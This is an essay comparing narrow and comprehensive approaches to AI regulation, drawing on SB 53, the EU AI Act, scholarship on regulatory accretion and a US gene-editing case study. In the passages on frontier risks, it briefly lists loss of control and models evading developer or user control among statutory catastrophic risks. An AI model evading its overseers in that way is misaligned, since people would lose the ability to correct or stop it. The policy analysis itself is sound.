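# Separate narrow AI rules or one comprehensive law: which adapts faster to frontier risks, and which leaves gaps

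## The two strategies and how to compare them

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Some write a separate, narrow rule for each technology or use as it appears, such as deepfakes, then recommendation feeds, then companion chatbots. Others pass one comprehensive statute that covers many kinds of AI across many sectors. Legal writers also call the narrow approach "vertical" and the comprehensive approach "horizontal". AI changes faster than most legislatures work, so either approach can fall behind when a new capability reaches the public. Narrow rules may not cover the new technology at all, while a comprehensive statute may apply to it but fit badly because the wording was written for older systems.

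China and the European Union (EU) are the standard examples of the two strategies. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) compared them for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. China's 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", its term for software that generates or alters images, sound and video, requires providers to obtain consent from people whose image or voice the software manipulates. A consent rule would make no sense for an algorithm that ranks news stories, and China regulates ranking algorithms separately. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers hiring software, police tools, chatbots and much else in one statute, which sorts uses by risk and attaches heavier duties to the riskier ones.

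Both strategies add to existing law, because the law of fraud, contract, negligence and consumer protection already applies to people who use AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) would rely mostly on such general rules. It argues that legislators who target a feared new tool often do so in ways that "reflect political alignments more than policy wisdom". But liability rules mostly operate after the harm. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws in five jurisdictions, points out that injured people must then show causation and fault, which is hard because AI systems are opaque. Compensation is also a poor substitute for preventing harms on the scale of a pandemic.

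Like general law, technology-neutral drafting describes functions or harms rather than naming a particular technique, so legislators do not have to rewrite the statute for each invention. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests combining this approach with guidelines from regulators, which are easier to amend. However, a comprehensive framework is not necessarily technology-neutral. The AI Act contains special rules for general-purpose AI models, which are a kind of technology.

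### Frontier models, frontier risks and AI agents

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are familiar examples. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and most of the legal trouble comes from that standard changing as the field advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its scores across many tests of general ability trail the best available by at most twelve months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar test that compares a model with everything that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. Both definitions keep pace with the field, but a company can't use either to determine, before it starts training a model, whether the law will cover it.

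Legislators therefore prefer something they can count, usually the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning.

The count of training operations is only a proxy for capability, and it has already become less reliable. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company instead, for instance on its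 yearly spending on AI research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four possible bases for a threshold: the developer's properties, the model's cost, its measured abilities, and its impact, such as the number of commercial users.

Frontier risks are the large-scale harms that such models could cause or assist, including help with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes these among the "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, and notes that some have already caused documented harm while others remain uncertain but potentially severe. Loss of control, the least familiar of these terms, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

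An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step actions through outside tools with little human involvement. An agent might find an email thread, write and send a reply, and book a flight, while a chatbot that only drafts the email doesn't count as one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies agents as a rapidly growing source of risk. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries on widely deployed agents, and only four agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent. Nearly all the agents it covered ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Legal duties on a few model developers would therefore cover the models behind most agents, but another company may decide which tools an agent can use and what it can do without asking for approval.

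### What a law covers and how the law grows

Discussions of the two strategies often merge two separate questions. The first is coverage, meaning which technologies, actors and harms a single instrument reaches. The second is growth, meaning how the law changes when something new appears. The legislature or government can issue a new instrument or amend an existing statute, or an agency can write delegated rules, which are detailed regulations made under powers the statute gives it.

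Governments with narrow AI rules often add new ones, as China does, while those with a broad law often amend it, as the EU does. But a legislature can also amend a narrow law every year or add special rules alongside a broad one. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* found no regime that was purely horizontal or vertical. It placed China in the middle because the country's internet regulator issues specific rules under broader parent statutes.

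One change to California's SB 53 affected only how the law could be updated. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation the definition of the developers it covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers replaced that power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature. This left the initial threshold the same, but moving it later would take a new act. California was also passing separate AI laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen from that season.

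Coverage has more than one dimension, and these can differ sharply in a law on frontier developers. SB 53 is narrow in whom it covers. Its duties apply to developers of models above the computation threshold, and its heavier duties apply only to those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

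The statute's definition of catastrophic risk applies to every sector, so an attack on a hospital and an attack on a bank both count if they are large enough. It covers the risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model may provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It may also, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

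A deepfake rule, by contrast, covers many possible offenders and one kind of harm. A frontier law on its own therefore leaves two large areas uncovered: harm to one person or a few people, however serious, and danger from developers below the law's threshold. California's legislature acknowledged the second gap in the statute's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counts three US states with frontier safety statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier frameworks and finds that they set largely the same duties, such as assessing and reducing risk, but differ on what to govern.

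### An early prediction from Europe and China

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan published their comparison in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared. The AI Act was still a draft and China had issued two regulations on algorithms, so their essay is a forecast about institutions that had barely begun to work.

They expected a horizontal law to give companies predictability, because it fixes the set of legal tools in advance, and to let regulators add new uses to existing risk categories. They thought it would also help where a sector's regulator lacks the capacity to consider AI. Its weakness, in their view, was that a law this broad has to be vague. The AI Act sets general requirements and relies on standards bodies to make them precise. Industry has historically driven those bodies, and weak standards could produce a weak law. National regulators might also interpret the same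 text differently. They doubted that a static law could remain effective as the technology changed quickly, so they thought the legislature had to be able to amend it.

The expected advantage of vertical rules was precision. A government could address an existing harm without working out how the same duty would affect every other use of AI, then reuse the tools that worked in its next rule. But O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warned that this could produce a patchwork that is costly to obey and poorly thought through as a whole, with each agency reinventing the same tools. Vertical rules also risk falling behind the technology. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan thought China partly avoided this problem because some of its requirements were so vague that officials could demand almost any change from a company. This adaptability comes from official discretion and has little to do with good drafting, and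 few democracies would want to copy it.

They concluded from these weaknesses that neither approach could work alone. A purely horizontal statute cannot specify meaningful requirements for every application, and unconnected vertical rules burden both regulators and companies. Europe and China already mixed the two approaches to some extent. Europe left the detail to standards bodies, while China used one algorithm registry across several rules. They also thought China's separate rules might become the basis for a general AI law, as its earlier internet rules had for the Cybersecurity Law.

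The AI Act's first draft, from April 2021, sorted applications by risk, but a general-purpose model has no single application, so the EU had to add separate rules for such models before it adopted the Act. This counts against the hope that new technology would fit the old categories, and in favour of the warning about amendment. The forecast of mixtures has held up better, at least among researchers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also expects effective regulation to depend less on one exhaustive statute than on instruments that work together. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each country's whole portfolio of instruments, because the best-known law can hide both the strengths and the gaps of the rest.

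### Four dates

A fair comparison of speed must measure the same three lags for every regime, each starting on the day a capability reached the public. The first lag runs to the first official draft of a rule that covers the capability, the second to the day the rule's duties became binding, and the third to the day an authority gained the power to penalise a breach. Using only one lag would mislead, since a government can publish a draft promptly and never pass it, or pass a law whose fines start much later than its duties.

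The draft used to measure lag has to cover the capability in question. The EU's proposal of April 2021 came 19 months before ChatGPT, but that doesn't give the EU a negative lag on chatbots built on general-purpose models, because the rules for those models came later.

For general-purpose chatbots, we measure regulatory delay from 30 November 2022, the date ChatGPT launched (*ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, HISTORY.com, 2025). OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview, so the public could use it immediately.

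Agents have no such clear starting date. AutoGPT, an early agent built on the GPT-4 model, could attempt market research or order food, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes its performance as not especially reliable. The better starting point is 22 October 2024, when Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced that developers could direct a leading model to look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. The feature was in public beta, available through a programming interface, and Anthropic called it error-prone. Working from screenshots alone, the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer.

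Ordinary consumers got access to agents later than developers, who had it in October 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced the release of a web-browsing agent to US subscribers of the company's Pro plan on 23 January 2025, and OpenAI built the agent into ChatGPT on 17 July. Measuring from July 2025 instead of October 2024 would shorten every lag on agents by almost nine months.

### Three kinds of gap

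A definitional gap exists when a capability or an actor falls outside the words of a rule. For example, a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered the o1-mini model. Key definitions can also be missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. A missing definition does not always leave a gap, since a technology-neutral duty may still apply, but courts and companies have to work out whether it does.

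A timing gap exists when a rule covers a capability but does not yet apply. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its provisions on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so for a year they bound no developer. A timing gap closes when the rule's start date arrives, unless lawmakers postpone that date, as the EU did for several of the Act's duties on high-risk systems through Regulation 2026/1744.

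An enforcement gap exists when a rule applies but the standards, staff or powers needed to enforce it are missing. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. This gap is the hardest to detect from the text of a law, so Prabhakar and colleagues do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance. Voluntary guidance, however detailed, does not count when measuring how long each strategy takes to put binding rules in force. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law.

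### What a short lag can hide

A government may act quickly on a risk other than the one at issue. China's early regulations centred on what officials call "harmful information", and the rule on recommendation algorithms required providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The speed of these regulations is evidence of how fast China can regulate online content, but not that it had dealt with AI help in making weapons.

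Lag also depends on the political system as much as on the choice of strategy. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* attributes differences in timing to the longer negotiations that broad laws require, the use of executive orders to bypass the legislature, and the ability of a centralised regulator such as China's to enact rules quickly. A short lag for a narrow Chinese rule could be due to its narrowness, the regulator's power, or both, and one case is not enough to tell which.

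Adopting a rule quickly also does not guarantee that it will work or last. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while delay leaves people exposed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting duties on developers of the largest models, came eleven months after ChatGPT, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

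## What scholarship says about the accumulation of rules

A government that responds quickly to each new technology will accumulate many rules over the years. Most research on this build-up, called regulatory accretion, predates AI law, and much of it concerns environmental regulation, where rules have accumulated for half a century. The research is relevant to both strategies because a comprehensive statute also contains many separate duties and grows with each amendment.

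### Three burdens on a company that wants to obey

The American law professors Ruhl and Salzman (2003) define accretion in *Mozart and the Red Queen* as "the progressive increase in the number of discrete regulatory compliance requirements". They count each duty that an agency could accuse a company of breaching, such as a limit on one pollutant from one kind of plant. One long statute may therefore cause more accretion than ten short ones.

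Critics of regulation usually object to rules that cost too much, confuse people or serve a special interest. Ruhl and Salzman wanted to isolate the effect of the number of rules, so they imagined a kingdom in which every rule is clear, fairly made and worth its cost, and every company tries to comply. They asked whether doubling the number of rules there would have any worse effect than doubling the work of complying.

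Some of the added burden is effort. Ruhl and Salzman compare compliance to doing sums. Anyone can add 2 and 2, but doing it 100,000 times takes a long while. Gathering information adds to the burden. If the sum is the number of chairs in a room plus the number of floor tiles, somebody has to count them, and the count may be late or wrong. A company can deal with both burdens by hiring staff and buying monitoring equipment. An agency can estimate what each new rule adds and decide when the total is unreasonable.

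The "system burden" comes from interactions between rules. In the analogy, one sum now requires adding the answers to problems 106 and 912, and another changes a problem the person has already solved. A single mistake can spread through the whole set, and working harder on any one sum does not prevent it.

Ruhl and Salzman give the example of a company that assigns one employee to each rule. Bob has to save water, so he removes thirsty plants from the company's land. Sally has to protect an endangered species that lives on those plants, so she orders more of them. Bigger budgets would only let Bob remove plants faster and Sally replace them faster. The two could agree on a plan, but then Sam, who handles greenhouse gas emissions, wants more vegetation to absorb carbon. If he chooses eucalyptus, which grows fast and needs a lot of water, he frustrates both of them. Their work conflicts even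 though each rule is sensible and each employee is doing their job.

Coordination becomes harder as rules accumulate because the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 5 rules make 10 pairs and 20 rules make 190. Most pairs never conflict, and many never apply to the same company. But if one pair in twenty did conflict, 5 rules would produce an average of 0.5 conflicts, and 20 rules would produce 9.5. This rate is only an illustration, as nobody has measured one for AI law.

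Interactions also undermine the usual test of a new rule, which compares its costs with its benefits. Ruhl and Salzman write the true cost of a rule X as a sum:

cost of X = direct cost of X + changes in the cost of obeying every other rule + any change that those adjustments cause in the cost of X itself

An agency can estimate a rule's direct cost but can't reliably estimate the rest in advance, so each rule may pass its own test while the whole set fails. Past compliance also matters, because a company that has obeyed 1,000 rules for twenty years has already bought equipment and trained staff in ways that limit how it can meet the next ten.

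To comply with federal air rules, Amoco began building a $41 million facility to trap benzene vapour from wastewater at its oil refinery in Yorktown, Virginia. A joint study by the company and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the early 1990s then found that far more benzene was escaping from the loading docks. Capturing it there would have cost $11 million, but no EPA rule covered the docks. This case is weak evidence for the system burden, since no two rules conflicted. It is better evidence that a definitional gap can persist even in one of the country's most heavily regulated industries.

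Ruhl and Salzman also surveyed environmental lawyers, who named the number of rules as the main obstacle to compliance. In the survey, 69% agreed that a large cut in the number would improve compliance and need not endanger the environment. Yet 55% also wanted more specific rules, which usually means more of them. The survey records lawyers' opinions, and Ruhl and Salzman do not measure how many violations come from interactions between rules. They also accept that one rule can make another easier to follow, as when a company uses a monitoring system it bought for one duty to meet another. The system burden is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

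### Why cutting rules is hard, and what might work instead

The Mozart of the title comes from the film *Amadeus*, in which the emperor complains of too many notes and tells Mozart to cut a few, and Mozart asks which ones. Ruhl and Salzman think regulators have the same problem. If nobody can trace a burden to a particular rule, regulators can't know which rule to repeal or what else the repeal would affect. Adding exceptions and clarifications increases the number of rules, and asking prosecutors to overlook harmless violations only leaves the choice to people with no better information.

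The experience of American states supports this pessimism, though partly for more ordinary reasons. Around 2000, nine states required agencies to review their rules periodically, and three had sunset clauses, under which a rule expires on a set date unless the government renews it. Illinois required a review of every rule at least every five years, but its agencies had not completed one in over a decade. The committee in charge blamed a lack of staff and money. Tennessee's legislature routinely voted to remove the expiry dates. In Florida, agencies repealed more than 5,000 rules after the governor challenged them to in 1995, then immediately began to issue hundreds of new ones.

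A sunset clause could still be useful in AI law, where a threshold can become outdated within a year or two. It would force lawmakers to reconsider the threshold by a known date. But Illinois shows that a review duty achieves little without people to carry it out, and an expiry date may create a gap if the legislature is deadlocked when the rule expires.

Caps on the number of rules avoid having to judge each one separately. McLaughlin and Wilt (2017), in *Regulatory Accumulation*, a brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of much regulation, recommend such caps and cite Canada's requirement to remove a regulation for each new one. By February 2016, this requirement had produced a net reduction of 20 regulations and saved businesses 344,000 hours of paperwork. They also suggest a commission modelled on the one that closed American military bases, whose recommendations Congress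 could block only by a joint resolution. This would stop individual members of Congress from protecting rules they favour, but the commission would still have to decide which rules to remove.

Ruhl and Salzman would instead change the kind of rule governments use. Where possible, they favour markets, such as permit trading under a ceiling on total pollution. Where a market does not fit, they would require companies to publish information. American companies that had to report their toxic releases cut the reported total from 10.4 billion pounds in 1987 to 2.57 billion in 1997, and industry sources and scholars credited much of the drop to the reporting requirement. Where disclosure does not fit either, they would regulate a facility's overall results. Under the EPA's Project XL, a plant could negotiate a contract for better overall environmental performance in exchange for relief from some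 specific rules.

These instruments work best when regulators can measure the harm. Frontier AI has no unit of harm equivalent to a ton of sulphur dioxide. Training computation is only a proxy, which makes a market in AI risk hard to design. A duty to publish information needs less precise measurement, so it is easier to apply to AI.

### Layering and drift

Political scientists have studied why legislators keep adding rules. *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, a 2023 review of this research by Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, explains that people who benefit from a policy organise to defend it, which makes it politically harder to abolish. Politicians also gain more credit for a new law than for tidying up an old one.

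Legislators who cannot replace a rule can usually still add to it. In 2010, James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen described this process, called layering, as attaching new rules to existing ones in a way that changes how the old ones work. For example, a new reporting duty might leave an older safety law intact but turn it into a source of evidence for lawsuits.

Hinterleitner and colleagues report an argument by the political scientist Steven Teles that a system produces more rules when it has many veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a bill. Teles compares veto points to toll booths, because whoever controls one demands something in return for letting the bill through, often an exception or an extra provision. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010, which reformed health insurance, ran to 906 pages after compromises with insurers and small businesses. Agencies then added about 10,000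 pages of regulations to implement it.

Drift happens when lawmakers leave a rule alone while the world around it changes. Jacob Hacker made the idea prominent in 2004 with a study of American social policy. The main welfare programmes had survived attempts to cut them, but Congress had not updated them to cover the new economic risks families faced. Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen included drift and layering in their 2005 account of how institutions change gradually. Opponents of a policy may prefer drift to repeal because they only have to block the update, not defend an unpopular vote.

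Computation thresholds in AI law can drift, as the o1-mini model showed. As developers get more ability from less training computation, a fixed threshold covers a smaller share of capable models, even though nobody has amended the law.

Where defenders of the old rule can block change, Mahoney and Thelen broadly expect layering if officials have little discretion in applying the rule, and drift if officials have a lot. Where defenders are weak, reformers can replace the rule or redirect it to a new purpose. By this reasoning, China's central government should be able to replace its AI rules more easily than the US Congress or the EU could. But Hinterleitner and colleagues note that research on policy growth has concentrated on democracies, so applying it to China is an extrapolation.

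### Counting rules, and the people who enforce them

Counting pages is the simplest way to measure accumulation. Ruhl and Salzman report that the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules of US federal agencies, grew from just under 60,000 pages in 1970 to 134,723 in 1998. The average legislative proposal from the European Commission grew from about 1,000 words in the early 1990s to more than 4,000 in 2021, according to figures that Hinterleitner and colleagues reproduce. But length is a poor basis for comparing countries, because legal traditions differ and some legislatures write longer laws.

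A grid is a better way to compare the two AI strategies than a count of laws. Researchers list the possible targets of policy in one field, such as particular pollutants, along one side, and the instruments, such as limits, taxes and subsidies, along the other. They calculate the share of cells a country has filled. Italy's environmental policy filled 5% of its grid in 1976 and 37% in 2018. This method counts every measure in a large statute and ignores a new act that merely restates an old one. A count of AI laws would make the EU look lightly regulated beside California, which passes many short acts.

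Hinterleitner and colleagues worry most about rules growing while the administration does not. In 21 wealthy democracies, the average portfolio of environmental policies grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020, while the capacity to implement them stayed roughly constant. This is partly because the ministries and politicians who make policy can often leave another body, or a lower level of government, to pay for implementing it. An overstretched agency then moves staff from old duties to new ones, or enforces whatever is easiest to check. A 2021 study the review cites found that environmental policies improved the environment only where capacity kept up.

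Either strategy can leave an enforcement gap if budgets don't grow with regulators' duties. A series of narrow rules can gradually overload one regulator or scatter small tasks among several, while a comprehensive framework may need its standards, inspectors and testing facilities all at once. The text of a statute often gives little indication of whether funding will keep up.

### Can broad wording avoid the problem?

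If lawmakers rarely replace old rules, one option is to word rules broadly enough to cover future technologies. Legal scholars have argued for decades about how well this approach, called technology-neutral drafting, works. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses distinguished four legal problems that new technology can cause: a need for special rules, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and obsolete rules. Broad wording helps most with obsolescence, but it can make uncertainty worse because a company may not know what a general duty requires.

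Bert-Jaap Koops treated technology neutrality as a matter of degree in a 2006 essay on regulating information technology. He thought a statute should be abstract enough to last but specific enough for people to know their obligations. This is sensible, but drafters must still guess how fast the technology will change. Brad Greenberg was more sceptical in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), which draws on copyright law. He argued that neutral drafting often defeats its own purpose, partly because lawmakers cannot foresee the technologies their words will apply to.

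A US copyright case shows both the strength and the difficulty of broad wording. The Copyright Act of 1976 covers public performances made by "any device or process". Aereo, a company founded decades later, streamed broadcast television over the internet and gave each subscriber their own tiny antenna and their own copy of the programme. It argued that these were thousands of private performances, which the Act would not cover. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014, by six votes to three. The Act's broad wording did cover the new technology, but establishing this took more than two years of litigation and depended largely on the service's resemblance to the cable television systems that Congress had meant to cover in 1976.

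Broad wording makes lag hard to measure. A technology-neutral duty may apply to a new AI capability on the day it appears, which would make the lag zero on paper. If companies and regulators disagree about whether the duty applies, the delay in practice lasts until a court or an authority decides. A regulator can shorten that delay by issuing guidance, if it has the staff and legal authority to do so.

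### What accumulation costs an economy

The best-known estimate of the economic cost of accumulated rules comes from Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020). They used RegData, a database that counts restrictive terms such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. They combined these counts with a model in which regulation can alter how much companies invest in improving their products, and fitted it to 22 industries between 1977 and 2012. In their simulation, if the amount of regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012, a difference of roughly 0.8 percentage points of growth a year.

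The figure depends on the model, since nobody can observe an America that stopped regulating in 1980. It also measures output, which does not fully reflect benefits such as cleaner air or fewer deaths at work.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used the same database and found no such damage to business dynamism, the rate at which companies start up and jobs move between employers. New establishments had fallen from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, while federal regulation had grown. They considered the theory that regulations accumulate like pebbles thrown into a stream, each harmless until together they dam it. If this explained the decline, dynamism should have fallen most in the industries where rules had grown fastest.

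They tested this on 75 industries from 1999 to 2013, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected the whole economy in a given year. More regulation had no statistically significant effect on start-ups, job creation or job destruction, even when they allowed for a delay of one or two years. When they separated companies by size, the only significant link was that large companies created slightly more jobs as regulation grew. Dynamism had declined in both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

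Both findings can be true. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that regulation, like a tax, could lower the level of economic activity without changing how often companies open and close. But their result weakens one popular explanation, that accumulated rules slow growth by keeping new competitors out.

British Columbia provides evidence closer to an experiment. In 2001, the Canadian province introduced a regulatory budget, a limit on the total stock of rules, and eventually cut that stock by nearly half. Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, compared the province with the rest of Canada before and after the change and estimated that its growth rate rose by about 25% relative to the other provinces (for example, 2.5% a year instead of 2%). The province also cut income taxes in 2001, which makes it harder to attribute the faster growth to the budget alone.

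None of this research measures AI rules, and it gives little reason to prefer either strategy on cost. RegData counts restrictive words, so its total is the same whether a hundred of them appear in one statute or across twenty. The case for a comprehensive framework has to rest on another advantage, such as the chance to reconcile duties while drafting them together.

### What the theories predict for AI law

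A narrow rule needs agreement from fewer interests than a comprehensive law, so it should be drafted and become binding sooner. This advantage should be largest for a visible harm with an obvious remedy, such as deepfakes. Evidence against this prediction would include a narrow bill that took as long as a comprehensive one, or a broad statute that clearly covered a new capability from the day it arrived.

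As narrow rules accumulate, companies should face more overlapping duties while some risks remain uncovered, as the benzene at Yorktown did. Signs of this would include two laws that require separate reports of the same incident, or a harmful capability that is close to the scope of several laws but covered by none. If Ruhl and Salzman are right about how rules interact, these problems should grow faster than the number of rules. They should be worst for developers of general-purpose models, since one model can fall under rules on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring at the same time.

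A comprehensive framework is likely to take longer to pass than narrow rules, and then to drift out of date as technology changes. When a new technology does not fit its categories, lawmakers will probably add a special chapter and leave the original structure in place. The EU's late addition of rules for general-purpose models already fits this pattern. A framework that handled AI agents through ordinary guidance, without an amendment, would be evidence against this prediction. A comprehensive statute also creates many duties at once, so it is likely to face more pressure to postpone them when standards and staff are not ready.

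Under the theory of layering, outright repeal should be rare for statutes and more common for instruments that one official can issue and revoke, such as President Biden's order on AI, which his successor revoked. If legislatures often repeal or replace their AI statutes within a few years, the theory fits AI poorly, perhaps because these laws are too new to have gained defenders.

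## Gene editing under American and European biotechnology law

Gene editing has already posed a similar test for both strategies. When it arrived, the United States regulated genetically engineered organisms through older statutes and one narrow rule on plants, while the EU used a single directive written for the purpose. Older genetic engineering, called transgenesis, inserts a gene from another species, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to insects. Gene editing usually changes or switches off one of the organism's own genes at a chosen place, so the finished organism need not contain foreign DNA.

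The best-known editing tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in June 2012. American and European lawmakers had not planned for the new techniques, which *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) credits with greater precision, speed and accessibility.

The American and European biotechnology laws correspond only loosely to the two AI strategies. The American statutes are general laws on pests, pesticides and food. The European directive deals with one family of techniques, although it covers all organisms except humans.

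### Older statutes, divided among three agencies

In 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It created no new law because the office thought existing statutes already provided "a basic network of agency jurisdiction". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food and animal feed, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would protect plant health, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides, including those that plants produce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was to regulate products by their characteristics and risks, regardless of how they were made.

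The USDA's own rule departed from that principle. The department's plant health service, APHIS, had authority over plant pests, which are organisms that injure plants or cause disease in them. In 1987, it began to require authorisation for any engineered plant made using a plant pest. This covered most engineered plants of the time, because developers usually used material from a pest to carry new genes into plants. But a plant edited without any pest material fell outside the rule's wording.

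Developers could ask APHIS whether a product needed authorisation through a process called "Am I Regulated?". In April 2016, the USDA told Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, that his CRISPR-edited mushroom, which browns more slowly than ordinary ones, did not need it. In a 2017 proposal, APHIS warned that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if their developers had not used a plant pest. It had amended the rule six times between 1988 and 2005 without changing the plant-pest trigger, so this gap is an example of drift.

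The other two agencies filled only part of the gap. The EPA reviews only plants that make pesticides, and the FDA's consultation on food from engineered plants is voluntary. A company could therefore sell an edited crop that made no pesticide without needing any agency's approval, although the general ban on selling unsafe food still applied.

No American statute dealt specifically with engineered livestock, so the FDA used its authority over veterinary drugs, which was a poor fit. The law defines a drug partly as something intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and in 2009 the FDA announced that DNA inserted into an animal met this definition. In 2017, it proposed to treat edited DNA the same way. A company that engineered a fish therefore had to show that the new DNA was safe for the fish and worked as claimed, as if it were a medicine.

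The FDA approved the first engineered animal intended as food, the fast-growing AquAdvantage salmon, in November 2015, about twenty years after the developer first approached the agency. Five years later, a federal court ruled that the FDA had not adequately examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. The old statute let the agency block the product, but its main tests were designed for medicines.

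### Sixteen years to revise one rule

The USDA was slow to revise its rules on engineered plants, even though agencies can usually change their own rules without waiting for a legislature, which should help them keep up with technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) traces the revision back to January 2004, eight years before CRISPR gene editing. Congress had widened the department's powers over harmful weeds in 2000, and APHIS, the USDA agency responsible for the rules, wanted to consider whether an engineered plant might become a weed as well as whether it was a pest.

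APHIS published a proposal in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew it in 2015. It published a second proposal in January 2017, which received 203 comments, and withdrew it after commenters warned that it would hinder innovation and create two inconsistent systems. APHIS published a third proposal in 2019 and adopted the final rule, known as SECURE, in May 2020. The rule took full effect in October 2021.

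SECURE based regulation on the plant's new trait instead of the method used to create it. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, along with combinations of plant, trait and biological mechanism that APHIS had already judged safe in terms of plant-pest risk. Other engineered plants could go through a new review, even if their developers had used no pest material. According to the Congressional Research Service, the USDA reported that reviews under the revised process took about 41 days on average.

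The new rule closed the old definitional gap for some plants and officially exempted others from review. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, and they could ask the USDA to confirm this but did not have to. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight".

Farming, food safety and environmental groups sued, and Judge James Donato annulled the rule on 2 December 2024. He found two failures of reasoning:

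- APHIS had spent more than a decade explaining why it should consider weeds, then left them out of the final rule without answering its own concerns.
- The exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced relied on a 1989 study that called the risks of such plants manageable. A 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that nobody should assume these risks were acceptable, and the rule did not address that conclusion.

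Donato agreed with APHIS that the statute let it choose how to use its powers over weeds, and he did not hold that the law required the USDA to review every edited plant. He also accepted the exemption for familiar traits, because the agency had acknowledged the contrary evidence and answered it with thirty years of its own risk assessments. A better explanation might therefore have saved much of the rule, although he doubted that APHIS would adopt the same rule again.

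By then, the USDA had exempted at least 99 plants. Donato left those exemptions in place because undoing them would have caused chaos, and he annulled the rule only from the date of his order. APHIS (2024) confirmed that its earlier decisions and active permits remained valid. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) reported that APHIS announced on 19 December that it would return to its pre-2020 rules.

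The groups that sued wanted more oversight, but the restored rule provides less in one respect. It again depends on plant pests, so it does not normally cover a plant edited without pest material, however unusual the new trait. Companies that use older methods must once again petition APHIS if they want it to stop regulating a crop. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports one such petition, which the agency announced on 9 November 2026. In slides presented in February 2026, APHIS acknowledged that companies must file a petition for each new insertion of a gene, even when the agency has already reviewed the same product.

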